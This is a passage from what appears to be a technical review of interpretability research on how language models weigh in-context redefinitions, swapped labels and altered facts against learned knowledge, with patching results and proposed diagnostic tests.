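The new value may overwrite the old one, so that by some layer the state at the second π contains 462 and no usable trace of 3.14. Alternatively, both values may stay active and push the model toward different answers. Layers can only add to the residual stream, so overwriting would require either that some component add a vector that cancels the old value or that the model never retrieve the old value.

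The two possibilities predict different results for the prompt "Let π be 462. π times 2 is". For both patches below, the experimenter must first find a layer where the state at the second π already contains the new value. Later positions must also be unable to attend to the definition, or the model could retrieve 462 from it again.

| Patch at the second π | If 462 overwrites 3.14 | If both stay active |
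|---|---|---|
| Replace its state with the average over prompts that give π many different values | No clear answer | The model returns to 6.28 |
| Replace its state with that of a fresh symbol defined as 462 | Almost no change | 924 gains on 6.28 |

In the first patch, averaging removes the particular new value, but if 3.14 is still present, averaging does not remove it, because it is present in all the prompts. The second patch is Wang's control applied to a constant. Its effect has to be measured by the logit difference, because the model may answer 924 with or without the patch.

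Existing evidence suggests, though only by analogy, that the old and new meanings coexist. Wang's interference scores show that the usual associations of "doctor" still affect the answer after the redefinition. In off-by-one addition, Gemma-2 returned to the ordinary sum when Ye and colleagues removed the function-induction heads, so the mechanism for producing that sum was still there. But the small effect of prior strength in Wang's data suggests that a definition also weakens the old meaning considerably. The truth for π may therefore lie between the two columns, with 3.14 weakened but still present.

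The answer may also depend on the layer. A model could recall 3.14 at the second π in its early layers and cancel it only after finding the definition. The first patch would then give 6.28 in early layers and no clear answer in later ones. An experimenter should therefore repeat both patches at every layer, separately for prompts where the model answers 924 and prompts where it answers 6.28. If the new value is present at the second π in both groups, the errors arise when the model uses the value, not when it looks it up.

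## Labels that contradict their meaning

A prompt can also redefine words by example. It might list film reviews with every favorable one labeled "negative" and every unfavorable one labeled "positive". As with a redefined π, the altered rule conflicts with the usual meaning, but here the model has to infer the rule from the examples. It doesn't have to calculate anything, because both labels already appear in the prompt.

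### Model size and swapped labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested Google and OpenAI models on six two-label tasks, such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech. Each prompt contained 16 examples per label. They swapped the labels on a growing share of the examples but still scored answers by the usual labels. A model that perfectly followed a full swap would therefore score 0%, and random guessing would score 50%.

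When all the labels in the examples were swapped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the original labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. PaLM models scored as low as 31%. GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, even at the largest size, 175 billion parameters. The researchers concluded that the ability to override a label's usual meaning emerges as models get larger.

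That conclusion is partly circular, because they classed even the largest GPT-3 as "small" on the grounds that it behaved like the smaller ones. OpenAI hadn't published the size of text-davinci-002, so the gap between it and GPT-3 could come from differences in training. The PaLM models are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in size. A model that kept to the usual meanings would have scored above 50%, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that it ignored the examples.

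A second experiment replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning to override. Models almost always did better with these than with swapped labels, but small models still lost much more accuracy than large ones. Small models are therefore worse at learning any new pairing from examples, and the labels' usual meanings make it even harder for them.

Fine-tuning on instructions improved the 8-billion-parameter PaLM by 9.6 percentage points with the labels "foo" and "bar", but no fine-tuned PaLM model scored below chance on swapped labels. The training seems to have increased both the models' use of examples and, to a greater extent, their reliance on word meanings.

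*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that later open models from the LLaMA and Falcon families also usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with normal ones, even with the largest number of examples tested.

### A rate that could only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, makes the stronger claim that examples in a prompt cannot redefine labels for small models (1 to 12 billion parameters). He gave eight open models of this size up to eight examples with swapped labels, and his main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero.

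The zero follows from the definition. If *y* is the usual label for an input and φ(*y*) is the label that the swap assigns to it, then

override rate = P(answer = y and answer = φ(y))

A full swap changes the label of every input, so no answer can match both the usual label and the new one. A model that followed the swap perfectly would also have an override rate of zero. The same is true of his three-label tasks, where each label is replaced by the next.

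His other measures are informative. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered after eight swapped examples, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Task | Number of labels | Usual label (%) | Swapped label (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 47.4 | 52.6 | 0 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 2 | 71.6 | 28.4 | 0 |
| Logical relation of two sentences (MNLI) | 3 | 58.9 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
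| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 43.9 | 20.8 | 35.3 |
| A perfect follower of the swap | Any | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Without examples, the model gave 90.4% of the film reviews their usual label, so eight examples raised the share of swapped answers from about 10% to 53%. That is a large change, but 53% is close to chance, so it doesn't show that the model learned the swap. On MNLI and AG News, the model gave the swapped label less often than expected by chance.

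Krishna Kumar also reports that models follow the swap only by becoming less accurate. With two labels, this too is true by definition, because every answer that matches the swap is wrong by the usual labels. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that up to eight examples were not enough for this model to apply the swap reliably.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, scored answers by the swapped labels instead. They gave up to 32 examples to seven models, each with about a billion parameters, and all seven did better than they had without examples. But a model without examples scores well below chance on this measure, so it could improve just by no longer using the default labels, without adopting the new ones.

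### A circuit for looking up labels

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how a model gets from labelled examples to an answer. They began with labels that have no relevant meaning, such as "foo" for a pleasant sentence and "bar" for a complaint. Each prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow, after which the model should write a label. They studied three base models (models without instruction tuning) of 3 to 4 billion parameters, mainly Qwen3-4B. They propose the following steps:

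1. About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers attend from each label token to the sentence before it and add the sentence's class to the label's residual stream. That position now holds both the label, "foo", and the class it goes with, "pleasant".
2. At the final arrow, other heads work out the class of the new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, two heads do much of this.
3. A signal that some label has appeared more than once reaches the arrow. This signal acts as a gate, which lets the next step proceed.
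4. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers attend from the arrow to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy those labels.
5. Later heads and MLP layers turn the copied information into logits, while about two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label.

The readers work like induction heads, except that they match a class instead of a repeated token. The stored class functions like a binding identifier, but it records what kind of sentence came before rather than which pair the label belongs to.

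#### The patching evidence

Gao and Gao measured each effect as a change in the margin, in nats (natural-logarithm units). The margin is the log-probability of the label the examples call for minus that of the other label. The table gives the main results for Qwen3-4B. The rows use different sets of prompts, so each effect is best compared with its own control.

| Intervention | Change in margin (nats) | Control |
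|---|---|---|
| Exchange "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt | −7.18 | None |
| Change one example's sentence to the other class | −2.87 | +0.08 for a new sentence of the same class |
| Patch the two query heads from a prompt whose new sentence has the other class | −0.53, out of −1.33 for the whole change | Under 0.05 in size for random pairs of heads |
| Remove 20 reader heads | −0.74 | +0.02 for random heads |
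| Remove 24 brake heads | +1.39 | +0.22 for random heads |

The first two interventions show that the class is stored in the keys, which attention heads match when they search, and the label in the values, which they copy. When the researchers exchanged the labels, patching only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the effect. When they changed a sentence, the effect went through the keys instead. In the eight most selective reader heads, patching the keys changed the margin by −0.55, and patching the values changed it by +0.10.

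No single head adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer's margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Their small individual contributions don't fully explain why many are needed, because when the researchers removed 17 of the 20 main readers and multiplied the output of the other three by four, they recovered only part of the loss.

#### The gate

Most text contains no labelled examples, so a model that copied a word after every arrow would usually be wrong. Reader heads avoid this by attending to the first token of the prompt when they have nothing to read. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head can't simply attend to nothing. Leaving aside the other positions, the share of a reader's attention that goes to matching labels is

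m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + e^S)

Here *N* is the number of labels in the examples, and *n* is how many of them match. *L* and *S* are the head's scores for a matching label and for the first token, both relative to its score for a label that doesn't match. In an invented example, two of four labels match, *L* is 2 and *S* is 3, so *m* is 40%. If *S* falls to 1, *m* rises to 76%.

The gate works mainly by lowering *S*. Sixteen heads in early layers detect repeated labels, and later heads carry the signal to the arrow. When Gao and Gao added this signal to prompts without repeated labels, the first token's lead over matching labels fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers. The model's accuracy fits this account, rising from about 20% with one example per class to 60–80% with two and 96% with six.

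Parts of the gate remain unexplained. Removing the sixteen heads eliminated only about half of the signal difference between prompts with and without repeats, and only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer passed through the readers' queries. The gate is also much weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, which still gave a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B. The attention formula fitted most heads on prompts with twelve examples but overestimated *m* for more than 90% of them on prompts with eighteen.

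An experiment by Gao and Gao suggests why models have a gate. They trained small transformers from scratch and found no gate when copying a matching label always gave the right answer. When copying never helped on prompts without repeats, a gate appeared in all four models that learned the task.

#### The brakes

Removing the brakes almost tripled the margin, but the model then tended to output whichever label came last, because the readers are biased towards recent examples. The brakes offset this bias on average, though changing the order of the examples still moved the margin by more than 1 nat on half of the prompts.

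### Following the examples or the word

Gao and Gao then used labels with relevant meanings, such as "animal" and "food" for sentences about those topics. They ran each prompt once with the usual labels and once with them swapped, and split the margin into two parts:

R = (margin with usual labels + margin with swapped labels) / 2

P = (margin with usual labels − margin with swapped labels) / 2

*R* is the part of the margin that follows the examples, and *P* is the part that follows what the words mean. The margin is *R* + *P* with the usual labels, where the two parts agree, and *R* − *P* with swapped labels, where they conflict. The table gives the results for four Qwen3 base models.

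| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with usual labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with swapped labels | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.35 | +1.05 |
| *R*, follows the examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| *P*, follows word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| *P*/*R* | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The influence of word meaning more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest, but the influence of the examples grows faster. At 0.6B the two cancel out, and at 8B the odds favour the swapped label by about 2.9 to 1. This agrees with what Jerry Wei and colleagues found, but it changes the explanation. The smallest model already has readers, brakes and a working gate, so following a swap doesn't require a new mechanism that only large models have. A gradual change in the balance can look like a sudden new ability when researchers record only which label is more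 likely.

*R* and *P* correspond roughly to *b* and *a* in the account of Memo Trap, where larger models did worse because the influence of the familiar proverb grew faster than the effect of the instruction. The opposite result here may be due to stronger evidence, since a dozen consistent examples could influence a large model more than a single instruction could.

However, *P* doesn't measure only the prior. If a model follows examples more readily when they agree with the meanings of the labels, *P* includes half of that difference. The four models also come from one family and have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models that Jerry Wei and colleagues tested.

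#### Where the two parts come from

The part that follows the examples passes through the label-lookup circuit, but it uses many more heads when the labels are meaningful. The heads the researchers had identified with labels like "foo" preserved only a quarter to a half of *R* across the three models. In Qwen3-4B, the researchers found 110 more heads, mostly readers and brakes, for a total of 189 of the model's 1,152. Keeping only these 189 heads active at the final arrow, along with the late MLP layers, preserved almost all of *R*, while a random set of the same size preserved none of it.

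The part that follows word meaning comes largely from outside the circuit. Removing MLP layers outside the circuit caused a loss of 3.8 nats with meaningful labels and 1.1 with arbitrary ones. Some heads suppress this part, since removing them raises *P*. Their combined effect grew from 1.7 nats in the 0.6B model to 4.0 in the 8B model, and the margin on swapped labels grew with it.

Gao and Gao single out this increase, but it is weak evidence that these brakes explain the change with model size. The combined effect of the readers also grew with each increase in size, and four models are too few to separate the two effects. The search covered 288 heads in each of the two smaller models and 640 in each of the larger ones, so the larger models had more heads that could contribute to the total.

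Instruction tuning increased both parts by about the same factor. In Qwen3-4B, it raised *R* from 2.87 to 7.30 and *P* from 2.52 to 6.75. The tuned model's preferences are much stronger, but examples and word meaning remain nearly balanced when they conflict.

### Overthinking and false induction heads

Following swapped labels is a success only if the swap is intentional. If the labels are mistakes, the model repeats them. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) treated swapped labels as mistakes. They gave 11 models prompts with up to 40 examples in which each class consistently had the wrong label, and counted the usual label as correct.

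Accuracy in the early layers, measured with the logit lens, was similar whether the examples had right or wrong labels. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the two accuracies separated around layers 13 and 14 on nearly all the datasets. With wrong labels, accuracy then fell in the later layers. The researchers call this "overthinking", because stopping early gives a better answer than running the whole model.

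| GPT-J | Accuracy with wrong labels (%) | Accuracy with correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4 | 65.5 |
| Without the layers after 16 | 47.7 | 64.0 |
| Without the attention heads after layer 16 | 47.6 | 64.5 |
| Without the MLPs after layer 16 | 38.0 | 65.8 |

The late attention heads account for almost the whole effect in GPT-J. In the larger GPT-NeoX, removing the late heads didn't help, and removing the late layers raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

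Halawi and colleagues then chose the five attention heads in GPT-J that attended most strongly to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input. They measured this on a small artificial task, in which a vegetable might be labeled "sport". These "false induction heads" raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one, while random heads had no such effect on average. Removing the five heads by setting their outputs to zero reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong ones by an average of 38.9% across 14 other datasets, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were correct. The remaining gap must come from other components or from damage done by the removal.

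By this description, false induction heads do the same job as Gao and Gao's readers. They find examples of the same class and copy their labels, which happen to be wrong. Ye and colleagues' function-induction heads instead carry an operation to apply to the new answer, although Ye and colleagues see the same two steps in both cases, a default answer followed by a change to it.

A control with neutral labels supports this sequence. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on one sentiment task, stopping early no longer gave better-than-chance accuracy. The early answer therefore seems to depend on the usual meaning of the labels, with later layers adding the pairing from the examples. The experiments give no evidence that the heads can distinguish an intentional swap from a mistake, and the gate doesn't distinguish them either, since it detects only that labels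 repeat.

### Fixation on uniform labels

Examples can also override a model's judgement when they all have the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models eight examples labelled "cat", then a description of a dog. No model preferred "dog" to "cat" more than 12% of the time. With a balanced mix of labels, the models preferred "dog" 51% to 86% of the time.

The logit lens showed "dog" ahead of "cat" almost every time in layers 9 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B, even with uniform labels. By layer 14, "dog" was never ahead. Liu describes this as a correct encoding that later layers override. But accuracy also fell with balanced labels, from nearly 100% in the middle layers to 49% at the end, so uniform labels worsen a drop that already occurs without them.

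Liu used activation patching to test which layers cause the change in Pythia-1B. Copying the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 from a prompt with balanced labels raised the probability of "dog" from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% the balanced prompt produced. This set ranked second among the 560 possible sets of three layers, which recovered 18% of the gap on average. Patching four attention heads in layers 7, 8 and 10 recovered 88% of the gap.

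Patching the layers is enough to restore the answer, but it may not recover the model's own earlier judgement. The patched values may instead carry over the word "dog" from the examples in the balanced prompt. Removing the heads that contributed most directly to "cat" didn't bring "dog" back, so other heads must be able to produce the same error.

It's debatable whether the model's answer is a mistake, because eight examples labelled "cat" fit the rule "always answer cat" and nothing in the prompt rules it out. One counterexample can make a large difference. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 0% with eight "cat" labels and 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog". Its position also mattered. A correct example just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect. In that test, nothing like Gao and Gao's brakes cancelled the advantage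 of the most recent label.

Liu also tried labels drawn from five unrelated tokens, including "foo", "bar" and "vex". Four models gave these tokens a combined 42% to 67% of the probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that a model treats the labels in the examples as a complete list of permitted answers. The label-lookup circuit could produce this behaviour because its readers can copy only labels that appear in the examples, but nobody has traced the circuit on these prompts.

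Another of Liu's experiments shows that a model isn't always limited to the labels in the examples and can extend the pattern to a missing category when the labels are familiar animal names. When the examples used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", Qwen3-8B still gave "dog" a probability of 41% for descriptions of dogs, half the 82% it gave when "dog" was among the labels. The smaller Pythia-1B gave "dog" only 3.5% in the same case.

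## Why the learned rule often wins

A model that answers "3" to "Redefine π as 462. What is the first digit of π?" has used the learned rule instead of the altered one, but the answer alone doesn't show why. The process could have gone wrong at any of five points between the prompt and the answer.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Not registered | No later state contains the new value | The model answers the same way whether the prompt gives 462 or 731 |
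| Not used | The model stores the new value but computes the answer without it | Researchers can recover 462 from the model, but changing the stored value doesn't affect the answer |
| Outweighed | The new value raises the score of 4, but recall raises the score of 3 further | Weakening recall is enough to produce 4 |
| Conditions misjudged | The model treats the rule as not covering this question | Stating more clearly when the rule applies is enough to produce 4 |
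| Answer not built | The model can't do what the rule requires | The model also fails when no learned answer competes |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model. For example, it might lose track of a rule in a long prompt and misjudge the rule's scope in a short one.

### The rule never registers

To register a rule, a model has to carry information from the definition to the later positions where the rule applies. If it doesn't, changing 462 to 731 in the definition should not change the answer. Comparing prompts with and without a redefinition is a weaker test, because almost any added text can disturb recall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a measurement on six models in which, in over 60% of cases, the models stopped giving their learned answer when a passage was added, even an irrelevant one.

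Some failures do look like this. GPT-3.5 failed most of the ThonPy comprehension checks, and *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) found a similar weakness in small models with altered facts. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for Poland's capital. Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters answered "London" less often when more unrelated prose separated the statement from the question. The models may have lost the statement, or they may have stored it but failed to retrieve it from further away.

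Larger models fit this explanation less well. When the researchers inserted 128 tokens of the same prose, Pythia 2.8B gave the false capital 93% of the time, up from 29%. That city appeared only in the false statement, so the model could hardly have failed to register it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* also reports that four of five models followed a single conflicting passage between 94% and 100% of the time. These tests change a fact rather than a procedure, but they are a reasonable guide to whether a model registers a one-line redefinition of π.

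### The model stores the rule but doesn't use it

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls stored information "inert" if it does not causally affect the answer. The paper looks for such information using a random-walk task from *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

In this task, the experimenter assigns 16 or 25 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", to the squares of a grid. A program moves at random from square to neighbouring square and records each word it lands on. The model sees only this list and has to continue it with any neighbour of the last word. In another version, the words lie along a line and the prompt lists random pairs of neighbours.

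As the list grows, the model's internal states for neighbouring words become more alike, so the states come to mirror the grid. Lepori and colleagues measured this with a quantity called Dirichlet energy, divided by the total for all pairs:

E = (sum of ‖h_i − h_j‖² over neighbouring words) / (sum of ‖h_i − h_j‖² over all pairs of words)

Here h_i is the average state for word *i* over the last 50 steps. A low E means neighbours have similar states. The researchers also measured how closely the distance between two words' states matched the number of steps between the words on the grid.

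#### The prefilled and instruction conditions

The researchers gave the task to Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and to OLMo-2 13B. In the prefilled condition, the walk forms the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continues it. In the instruction condition, the walk is in the user's message and the model has to give the next word in its reply, so several formatting tokens separate the walk from the answer.

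For each model, layout and condition, the researchers used the walk length at which the states best matched the layout. They then tested 1,000 random arrangements of the words. The models reliably gave a valid next word in the prefilled condition but struggled to do so in the instruction condition. The paper plots this gap but doesn't state its size in the text.

The models' states mirrored the layout about equally well in both conditions, and slightly better in the instruction condition, so poorer representations can't explain the gap. Giving the models 1,500 steps or pairs in the instruction condition didn't help.

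#### Using the layout for a new task

In a further experiment, the models were given the walk followed by worked examples that paired each word with another at a fixed offset, such as two squares below it. They then had to apply the same rule to a new word. The open models did best on the 4-by-4 grid, where they got about 40% right with offsets of one and two squares. For the one-square rule, this is weak evidence that they used the grid, because choosing any neighbour seen in the walk would score 33%.

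When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models scored over 75% on that grid. They could often work out the rule once they had the layout, so their main difficulty was using a layout they had to infer. But the states for the same words matched the grid less closely in the worked examples than in the walk. Information about the layout was therefore partly missing where the models needed it, so they may have failed to retrieve the layout as well as to use it.

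Reasoning models had a similar problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 had some success when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates. These models date from 2025, and the results don't show how newer ones would do.

#### Whether the model ever uses the layout

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler account of the next-word task. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so an induction head can give a valid answer by copying the word that followed the current one earlier in the walk, without any map of the grid. Arditi also found that removing these heads substantially reduced performance.

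This account could also explain the gap between the two conditions. In the prefilled condition, the model predicts from the last word of the walk, the word an induction head has to match. In the instruction condition, it predicts from a formatting token, so another component must first copy information about that word to the token's position. If so, the grid-like states might be a by-product that did not determine the answer in either condition.

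In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tested the role of these states in Llama-3.1 8B. They copied the state at the end of a grid walk into a prompt with a ring walk that ended in the same word. In late layers, this shifted the model's preference almost completely to the word's neighbours on the grid, including neighbours never paired with it in the ring prompt. However, those pairs may have occurred in the grid prompt, where an induction head could have copied them before the transfer.

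In their other intervention, the researchers averaged the difference between grid and ring states over many prompts, rather than using a state from a single prompt, and added it to new ring prompts. This produced 45% of the full shift, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. They conclude that the model uses both copying and a representation of the layout. If so, these states do affect the next word in an uninterrupted walk, and the failure in the instruction condition may depend on how the prompt asks for the answer.

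#### What this implies for learned rules

Unlike redefining π, the random-walk task gives the model no strong learned answer to fall back on, because "apple" has no usual neighbour on a grid. The experiment therefore shows that information can go unused without competition from a learned answer, but not that unused information is why learned rules win. Wu and colleagues' room task is closer to redefining π, since GPT-4 stated the swapped directions correctly and then placed objects in the wrong positions. But that result alone doesn't show whether GPT-4 failed to use the rule or used it too weakly.

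Finding 462 inside a model wouldn't answer the question either. Researchers often look for stored information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read it from the model's internal states. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026), a probe recovered information about which spoken words were stressed, though the models didn't report it when asked. The paper notes that a successful probe doesn't show that a model can use the information when it writes. To test that, an experimenter has to change the internal state and see whether the answer changes.

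### Recall outweighs the rule

Under this explanation, the model does use the new value, but the learned answer still gets the higher score. In the terms used for Memo Trap, *a* is larger than *b*. The main evidence comes from two studies of prompts that contradict a fact.

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with the wrong capitals and asked for each country's capital. For each attention head in Pythia 1.4B, they calculated how far its output favoured the recalled city over the one in the prompt. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model can complete with "Google" or "Apple".

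| Model and heads | Answer favoured | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, head 15.7 | Recalled | Multiply its values by −0.7 | Prompt's answer rose from 26% to 86%; recalled answer fell from 43% to 4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, one head in layer 19 | Prompt's | Amplify its values | Prompt's answer rose by 12 points; recalled answer fell by about 20 |
| GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 | Recalled | Multiply their attention to the prompt's answer by 5 | Recalled answer rose from 4% to 50% |
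| GPT-2 small, same two heads | Recalled | Remove both | Recalled answer fell from 4.1% to 0.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B, three heads in layers 17 to 21 | Recalled | Multiply their attention to the prompt's answer by 5 | Recalled answer rose from 30% to 50% |

Head 15.7 seems to store geographical knowledge, since the tokens it promotes most strongly are often related to places. Multiplying its values by −0.7 reverses its contribution instead of removing it, so the result shows that this head can control the answer, but not how much it normally contributes. The same intervention didn't work on a broader set of facts.

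The two GPT-2 heads instead attend to "Google" and lower its score, while doing little to raise the score of "Apple". The learned answer can therefore win because the model suppresses the new one, even if recall gets no stronger.

Yu and colleagues also found it harder to make the model recall the true capital than use the false one. Amplifying head 15.7 raised the share of recalled answers only from 43% to 50%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) likewise concludes that copying is easier to induce than recall.

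#### Copying in the original tests

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results of Ortu and colleagues in GPT-2 and Pythia. They first had to correct the test set, because GPT-2 could produce the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the competition was much less concentrated in a few attention heads. Changing the most influential heads raised the share of recalled answers only from 15% to 22%.

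Another version of the test replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" GPT-2 then gave the recalled answer 50% of the time, up from 5%, so much of the prompt's original advantage probably came from the model copying the end of a repeated sentence. When the two suppressing heads' attention was amplified as before, the model gave the prompt's answer in only 175 of 4,329 cases, but it gave neither answer in more than 1,300, which shows that the heads could suppress one answer without supplying another.

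Amplifying the suppressing heads usually made the model favor the recalled answer in prompts about vehicles or computers, but not in most other categories. These two subjects made up over half of the original prompts, and product names such as "Honda Aviator" often contained the correct answer.

#### Heads that change sides

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) question whether attention heads can be divided into "memory heads" and "context heads". They ranked the heads in Gemma 2B by their effect on prompts with a single contradictory sentence. Two of the top four heads had the opposite effect when a longer, coherent passage supported the false claim.

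Combining interventions could also make them less effective. With a coherent passage, the probability of the recalled answer was 3%. Removing the most helpful head raised it to 12% and removing the top three raised it to 24%, but removing the top ten raised it to only 14%. Li and colleagues suggest that changing earlier heads affects what later heads do by altering their input.

They show mathematically that one head in a simple two-layer transformer can do both jobs. It gives the recalled answer when

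e^(C2) × C4 > e^(C1) × C3

and the answer from the prompt when the inequality goes the other way. C1 and C2 determine how strongly the head attends to the prompt's answer and to the subject of the fact. C3 and C4 determine how strongly it then promotes the prompt's answer and the recalled answer. In this model, competition doesn't require two opposing groups of heads.

#### Size and familiarity

If competition explains the errors, models should fall back on recall more often when they know a fact well. Yu and colleagues found that recall was more frequent for more common countries and in larger models. Fouilhé and colleagues confirmed the effect of size across their 31 models and six kinds of fact, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between model size and the rate of recalled answers. This is partly because larger models know more. The smaller Pythia and GPT-2 models couldn't name any of the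 authors in one set of questions, even without a contradiction, so they had nothing to recall.

The effect of familiarity was less consistent. It was clear in 17 of the 31 models but absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Those two models may have been trained on so much text that it covered even uncommon countries well, or the word counts the researchers used may not match those in the models' training text.

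These studies give good evidence that competition affects recalled facts, at least in small and medium-sized models. As with swapped labels, the two answers separate mainly in the later layers. But in most of these tests the model could copy the altered answer from the prompt, whereas applying an altered rule often requires a calculation. Nobody appears to have shown that weakening recall makes a model get such a calculation right.

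### The model misjudges when the rule applies

A model also has to determine whether a rule applies to the question. It may treat a redefinition as a mistake, or as irrelevant to a question about a physical quantity. It may also apply a correct adjustment to the wrong cases, as Gemma-2 sometimes did in base-8 addition. If this is the problem, telling the model which cases the rule covers should be enough to correct the answer.

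The wording of a prompt matters. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement the same and changed only the request, for example from a question to "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In Qwen3-14B, this changed the rate of recalled answers by up to 95 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 80 as the maximum). But "of course" might also strengthen recall because true statements often follow it, so a large effect of wording doesn't prove that a model has misjudged the scope.

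Further training after the initial phase lowered the average rate of recalled answers by 13 points in Qwen3 models but raised it by 21 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models. This may be because developers differ in how they train models to handle conflicting information. A model trained to resist false claims in a document may also resist a deliberate redefinition.

Small base models may hardly judge whether they are meant to accept a false statement in the prompt. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with other opening words and found that GPT-2 still nearly always gave the prompt's answer. It gave the recalled answer in 5.0% of cases after "Redefine", 1.9% after "Review" and 3.4% after "Fact Check". A model that understood these openings should have given the recalled answer least often after "Redefine".

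There is also some evidence against this explanation in the random-walk task. The models might have failed to notice that the worked examples were related to the walk, so Lepori and colleagues put three complete demonstrations in the prompt, each with a 500-step walk and three examples. The open models still did poorly. The reasoning models improved when the prompt mentioned the grid and explained that the examples mapped one position to another, but that hint also revealed part of the layout, so it did more than clarify that the examples applied to the walk.

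### The model can't build the required answer

A model may have the new rule and apply it to the right question, but be unable to carry out the operation. It might then fall back on the learned answer, so getting that answer doesn't rule out this kind of failure. We can test for it by removing the learned answer and keeping the operation. A model that can't find the first digit of 462 should fail even when the question doesn't mention π.

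The explanation is most plausible for long calculations. For example, one reasoning model failed to solve any of the longest base-7 products in 32 attempts. In the random-walk experiments, some open models made many errors even with the coordinates, so inferring or applying the rule was part of their difficulty. The Gemini models scored nearly perfectly with the coordinates, so that was not their main difficulty.

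A single correct answer is weak evidence that a model can construct answers in general, because the model may have copied part of the prompt. Correct answers for the same operation with many different numbers would make copying a less likely explanation.

### Testing the explanations on π

The larger models that failed Redefine probably didn't fail because they couldn't read the first digit of a number or register the redefinition. PaLM did worse on the task as it grew, but larger models should be at least as good at reading a first digit. One worked example from a different item also raised PaLM 540B's accuracy by 25 points. That example couldn't have supplied the information that π was 462, so the model must have been able to register the redefinition on the items it corrected.

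The remaining explanations are that the model didn't use the new rule, that recall outweighed it, or that the model misjudged its scope. The studies of recalled facts favor the second explanation, but the gain from the worked example is consistent with all three. The Redefine scores cover many kinds of item, so we can't tell from them what happened with π.

Five measurements on a model that answers "3" would narrow this down:

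1. Ask for the first digit of 462 without mentioning π.
2. Copy the state at the second π into a prompt that only asks the model to repeat a number, and see whether it writes 462.
3. Change 462 to 731 and measure how far the model's preference moves from 4 to 7.
4. Weaken the components that promote 3 and see which answer replaces it.
5. Add "Use the new value of π in the next question."

For the third measurement, let

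D = [logit(4) − logit(7)] with 462 − [logit(4) − logit(7)] with 731

A D near zero means the new value has little effect on the answer, while a clearly positive D means it affects the answer, even if 3 still has the highest score. Taking the difference between the two prompts removes any general preference for one digit.

| Explanation | First digit of 462 | Number recovered from π | D | Recall weakened | Scope stated |
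|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not registered | 4 | Not 462 | Near 0 | No clear answer | 3 |
| Not used | 4 | 462 | Near 0 | No clear answer | 3 |
| Outweighed | 4 | 462 | Positive | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Conditions misjudged | 4 | 462 | Near 0 | No clear answer | 4 |
| Answer not built | Wrong | 462 | Near 0 | No clear answer | 3 |

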